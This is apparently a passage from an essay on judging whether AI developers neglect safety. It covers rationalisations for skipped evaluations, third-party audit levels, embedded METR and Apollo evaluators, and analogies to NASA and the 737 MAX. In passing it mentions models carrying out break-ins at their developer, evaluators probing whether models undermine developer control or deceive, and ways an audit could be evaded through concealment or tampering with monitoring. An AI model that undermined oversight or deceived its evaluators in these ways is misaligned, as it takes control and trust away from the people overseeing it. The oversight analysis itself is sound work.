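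Gallagher reports that when The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had run extra safety evaluations and that their results supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

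Google's general point is reasonable, because developers constantly adjust their products and repeating every test after each change would waste time that testers could spend on new dangers. But the promise in Google's framework depends on what a system can do. A twelvefold improvement in the odds of solving a problem may call for new tests even if the underlying model is the same, because an attacker can use the improved system whatever it is called.

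OpenAI also argued that a rule didn't apply when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The model was the first it classified as having high cybersecurity capability, which appeared to trigger safeguards against the model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. Companies do write unclear rules by accident, but OpenAI's reading made the lack of a good test a reason to require fewer safeguards.

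### "Safety is everyone's job"

Musk gave this reason for xAI's lack of a safety department. The best argument for not having one is that a separate department can be powerless, while engineers who feel responsible for safety can fix problems as they write the code. NASA's history partly supports him. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the programme they were supposed to supervise and did nothing to reverse the drift over O-rings or foam.

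The same history shows how spreading responsibility more widely can go wrong. NASA cut its safety staff, assuming that its contractors would take over more of the work, and the board called this assumption faulty. All responsible parties had to sign off each flight, which the board concluded had in effect made no one accountable. If safety is everyone's job at an AI developer, an outsider should still be able to learn who can stop a release and when somebody last did.

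One of xAI's decisions makes its claim harder to believe. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. One score just inside the limit could be a coincidence, but if many models scored there, the pattern would be suspicious, as it is when many companies just meet their profit forecasts.

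### "Earlier models caused no disaster"

Barkett and colleagues think AI developers rely too heavily on good safety records. When a company releases a model and nothing goes wrong, people take this as confirmation that both the model and the tests were good, so it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests next time. A good record is real evidence when the next system resembles the last ones, which is why insurers charge less to experienced drivers with no accidents.

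The shuttle shows how little a short clean record can prove. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about one in 57. If every flight had carried that risk, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss would have been

(1 − 2/113)^24 ≈ 0.65

Even if each shuttle flight had a 2 percent chance of failing, a risk few people would accept on an airliner, NASA was more likely than not to complete its first 24 flights without a failure. Those successes make a risk above about 12 percent per flight unlikely, but they don't show whether the risk was 2 percent or 0.01 percent.

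An AI developer learns even less from its record, because each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

OpenAI's decisions to keep testing despite the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack somewhat resemble the O-ring history, but we can't tell from them whether the staff felt reassured because no disaster had happened yet.

### Telling a rationalisation from a sound reason

A rationalisation is a justification that people adopt because it permits a decision they already favour, whether or not they believe it. It may still be a good argument. An observer therefore can't dismiss a developer's reason just because it is convenient, but four questions can help:

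- **Did the developer state it before the rule became inconvenient?** Nobody can have invented an exception to escape a particular test result if it was on record before the result came in.
- **Does it specify what evidence would reverse it?** "We will skip this test unless the new model scores 5 points higher" can turn out to require the test. "We judged the test unnecessary" can't.
- **Would it excuse any cut at all?** If the argument for shortening a test from four weeks to two works just as well for dropping the test, it sets no limit.
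- **Does the developer's conduct match it?** A company that blames a shortage of testers should be trying to hire some.

The answers are evidence, not proof. Suppose developers state 60 percent of their sound reasons in advance, but only 20 percent of their rationalisations. Learning that a reason first appeared afterwards would then double the odds that it is a rationalisation, raising a probability of 50 percent to 67 percent. The four answers also overlap, so an observer shouldn't multiply their effects as if they were independent.

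Anthropic's fear of less careful rivals does fairly well on the first question, because Anthropic had already said in the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. But that exception applied only after a rival had acted, and the 2026 change removed the pledge without waiting for a rival to act. Anthropic had also let people believe that the pledge was binding.

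Anthropic does say what would change its behaviour, in its conditional promise to match its competitors' precautions. But it admits that it often won't be able to tell whether the condition is met.

On its own, the argument about rivals would justify almost any cut to safety work, because a developer will nearly always have a rival. Anthropic limits the argument by keeping other promises, such as those on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

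Anthropic's conduct is mixed. In August it paused some higher-risk training, which a company that put keeping up with rivals above everything else would not have done, though it did so after break-ins by its own models. But Gallagher reports that it endorsed California's AI safety law and then wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with it, with risk levels but no binding safeguards. The law applies to Anthropic's rivals too, but each company writes its own framework, so a strict one would still have bound Anthropic alone. The argument about rivals can therefore explain this choice as well, which shows how broadly it can be applied. It is a serious argument against one company pausing alone, but a much weaker one for keeping detailed commitments out of a legally enforceable document.

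Google's reason for not publishing new tests of Deep Think, that the underlying model was unchanged, is weaker. Its framework had made improved performance a trigger for new evaluations, and Google gave this reason only after The Midas Project asked. Evidence could refute it, since it fails if Deep Think was running on a new model. If Gallagher's inference is correct, it was. A developer could also use the same reason to avoid publishing new tests of nearly any upgrade, by calling the upgrade a new mode of an old model.

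However, Google may have acted better than its justification suggests. If it ran adequate additional tests, as it says, then it didn't neglect the testing, but it did fail to publish the results. A bad justification is a reason to ask for those results before judging whether the testing was neglected.

### Why sincerity is poor evidence of care

None of the four questions depends on whether the speaker is sincere. *Motivated explanation* points out that excuses can be dishonest, but that people sometimes sincerely explain their own behaviour in the same self-serving way. Even if an outsider meets a developer's executives and finds them honest, the developer may still have drifted into neglecting safety.

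Proof that a developer's leaders sincerely believe they do enough safety work is more reassuring if neglect is usually deliberate than if it usually comes about through drift. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of neglect at 30 percent, and the leaders of every careful developer sincerely believe they do enough. If neglect is mostly deliberate, perhaps 20 percent of neglectful leaders believe the same, and proof of sincerity would lower the observer's estimate to 8 percent. If neglect is mostly drift, 80 percent of neglectful leaders might believe it, and the estimate would fall only to about 26 percent.

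Even people who risk their own money can be wrong. Bénabou cites research by Cheng and colleagues on managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers believed in the market they were helping to inflate: they were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts in other fields to buy a house at its peak, and slower to sell as prices fell. Likewise, an AI executive's decision to keep all their company shares is good evidence that they are confident, but poor evidence that their confidence is justified.

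A developer's staff can come to believe more sincerely that it is careful enough while its safety work stays the same or gets worse. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers doubt that it is careful enough. If half of the doubters leave each year and the company replaces them with people who trust it, about 8 doubters will remain after two years. An outsider who interviews the staff will then find much more agreement that the company is safe, even if it has run no extra tests.

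## Letting outsiders inspect the developer

An outsider who can read a developer's test logs doesn't need to rely on its staff being sincere. In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to non-public information examines a developer's records, systems and claims. The auditor can measure safety effort directly, while other outsiders have to guess it from the speed of progress.

Suppose a developer has promised its safety researchers a certain amount of compute, and an auditor checks the usage records. If 90 percent of neglectful developers and 5 percent of careful ones fall short of such promises, a shortfall has a likelihood ratio of 18. It would raise the probability of neglect from 30 percent to 89 percent, while a kept promise would lower it to about 4 percent. By comparison, the release of an AI model whose efficiency was one standard deviation above average had a likelihood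 ratio of only 1.15.

An inspector can also test the innocent explanations for fast progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about training, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI doing research work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

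METR estimated that the rate of progress on Anthropic's own capability index had risen to 1.9 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it contributed 0.72. That leaves 0.18 for other causes, which could include better hiring, luck or dropped safety work. The 80 percent is very uncertain, and METR was studying acceleration, not neglect, but outsiders had no comparable way to separate these causes. They also couldn't see the full acceleration. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

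### The auditing proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors check whether developers' claims about safety and security are true, and whether developers follow their own policies, the law and industry best practice. An observer needs the same standards to identify neglect. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

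Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An audit of one model can be correct and still mislead, because the company may have a riskier model that only its staff use, or may relax a filter the day after the audit ends. It may protect its public product well but store the model itself insecurely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model also come too late for problems like the Hugging Face attack.

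Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
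| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of test logs, compute and decision records, interviews across teams | Negligence, cherry-picked results and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself |
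| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An observer worried about neglect needs at least a level 2 audit. At level 1, auditors mostly rely on the company's own account of what it does, so a clean result is weak evidence of effort. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They didn't expect levels 3 and 4 to be feasible before 2027.

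At level 2, the findings depend heavily on how the auditor picks the sample. If a developer skipped a required test before 5 percent of its internal deployments, an auditor who checked 30 deployments at random would have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one case. Checking 60 would raise the chance to 95 percent. But the auditor would find no cases if the developer had left those deployments off the list from which the sample was drawn.

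Auditors also need agreed criteria for how much safety work is enough, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would benefit from more demand for it.

### Which records to ask for

Five kinds of record would be most useful for distinguishing neglect from other explanations. A developer could publish a summary of each and show the details only to an auditor.

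| Record | What it would help establish | What the developer could publish | What only the auditor should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by purpose | Whether safety research got its promised share, and whether a larger training run explains fast progress | Safety's share of the total each quarter | Total compute and the size of each training run |
| Staff time by purpose | Whether safety staff do safety work or help with launches | Safety's share of technical staff time, and how the company defines it | Individual projects and names |
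| Test logs | Which tests the company ran, dropped or failed before release | Names of tests, dates and model versions | Test questions, dangerous answers and ways around safeguards |
| Overruled objections | Whether anyone investigated the dangers that staff identified | Numbers raised, investigated and overruled | Messages and the identities of those who objected |
| Incident records | How quickly staff noticed failures and what they changed | Counts by severity, with dates | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |

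The compute and staff records would show how much effort a developer puts into safety, while the other three would show whether that effort affects its decisions. At OpenAI, an auditor reading the incident records in early July could have connected the warning signs that different teams had seen and asked about them before the tests resumed.

Percentages can mislead if companies define safety work differently. An auditor could check a random sample of projects to see whether a company had relabelled other work as safety research. A large developer may also use a smaller share of its compute for safety than a small one does, but far more safety compute in total.

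Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it regards compute and training information as commercially sensitive. But the share of compute used for safety would reveal much less than the details of a training run. A rival that learned the share was 12 percent wouldn't learn from it how to build a better model.

### Inspectors at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

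Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

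METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration shows that redactions can prevent readers from properly checking an outside investigator's conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study began before the new arrangement and is separate from it. Reports published under the new terms may reveal more.

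METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This matters for judging neglect because a developer that doesn't notice it has crossed a threshold may not take the precautions it has promised.

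### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which models learn by trial and error, and to test the company's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

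Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say the access granted falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

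Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

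These four projects could reveal a lot about OpenAI's models, monitoring and tests. As OpenAI and the assessors describe them, none is designed to examine how much compute and staff time safety work receives, or what happened to employees' objections. Even if the reports found no problems, they would not answer the allegations in *The New York Times* about ignored warnings.

### Laws and the White House accord

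Anthropic and OpenAI invited these inspectors voluntarily and can change the terms. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If such limited projects are enough to meet those commitments, a signature on the accord is little evidence of a thorough audit.

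Governments can compel developers to give the access that outside evaluators have to negotiate. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission request documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

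The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. They suggest three levels of access, from querying a model to full access to its internals. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access for less than a week, while the longest category of access time in the paper is more than 20 working days.

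American states are also addressing the problem, with an audit law in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California. A registry can exclude unqualified firms, but a developer can still choose the most lenient firm on the list unless someone else makes the choice.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows that inspection can fail even when the law requires it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the work on its behalf. Boeing has had a unit of such employees since 2009. When it developed the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and paid the unit's members, even though they were supposed to represent the FAA.

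The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group left MCAS out of its report, and manuals for American airlines didn't mention it. In both crashes that followed, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS.

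An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in 2020, found that some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about a simulator test in which a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic, but the representatives didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

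The inspectors depended on the company for their careers, the FAA knew mainly what Boeing told it, and some officials were still relying on an outdated description of the software. AI evaluators from METR or Apollo aren't the developer's employees, so they don't depend on it for their careers in the same way. The other two weaknesses apply to them at least as much, because AI systems change far more often than aircraft do.

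Delegation isn't always a mistake. The FAA used it for decades while flying became very safe, and the manufacturer's engineers often know the design best. In December 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the members of these units and introduced penalties for pressuring them. Regulators that rely on private AI auditors could likewise control who does the audits.

### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

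Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Mowshowitz relays a press report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, so Goodfire may have less reason to please OpenAI.

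Nonprofits can also depend on developers, as METR does for access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

A dependent auditor's approval is weaker evidence of care than an independent auditor's. For example, an independent auditor might report neglect at 80 percent of neglectful developers and, by mistake, at 5 percent of careful ones. Its clean report would then lower a 30 percent suspicion of neglect to 8 percent. If a dependent auditor reports neglect at only 30 percent of neglectful developers and 2 percent of careful ones, its clean report would lower the suspicion only to 23 percent. Its criticism would still raise the suspicion from 30 to 87 percent, because it rarely reports neglect at careful developers.

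Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that fees never depend on the findings. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. They also want an oversight body that can inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation, similar to the body that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies.

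These rules wouldn't prevent a developer from staging the evidence. Auditors can make that harder by choosing their own samples, arriving unannounced and comparing the company's total compute with the training runs it has disclosed. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions if a developer refuses access without a good reason.

Skill and time are also scarce. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR's acceleration study had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for about eleven weeks, which may be enough to answer one well-chosen question but not to check how a whole company handles safety. Many people with the right skills used to work for AI developers and still own shares in them, so strict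 independence rules would shrink the pool further.

### Security, secrecy and cost

Developers worry that inspectors will leak information or become a target for thieves. Charnock and colleagues take this seriously, noting that an evaluator who can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse the model, and that one who works for several developers could accidentally carry ideas between them. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can reveal details of its design.

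Other industries protect sensitive information with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and limits on what each inspector can see, and AI developers could do the same. Technical protections are less mature. Brundage and colleagues describe a system that keeps both sides' information private during a test, but researchers have tried it only on small systems outside normal production. For most questions about neglect, though, an auditor needs logs and records but not a copy of the model.

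The need for secrecy justifies limiting what auditors publish more than it justifies limiting what they see. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that revealing exactly what was speeding up its research would show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether all the redactions were necessary. Anthropic could give the full report to a regulator or oversight body, which could then confirm publicly that the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

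Audit fees are small for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so a $5 million audit would add about 0.01 percent. Staff time and delays matter more, especially if the few engineers who can answer an auditor's questions are also fixing security problems. A standard contract and a single contact person would reduce the burden.

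Inspection would still cause some delay, and under a voluntary system that delay would fall on the developers that agree to it. In a close race, a careful developer could fall a few weeks behind a careless one that refuses. Brundage and colleagues therefore want most developers to take part, which would spread the delay more evenly and let auditors compare records across companies.
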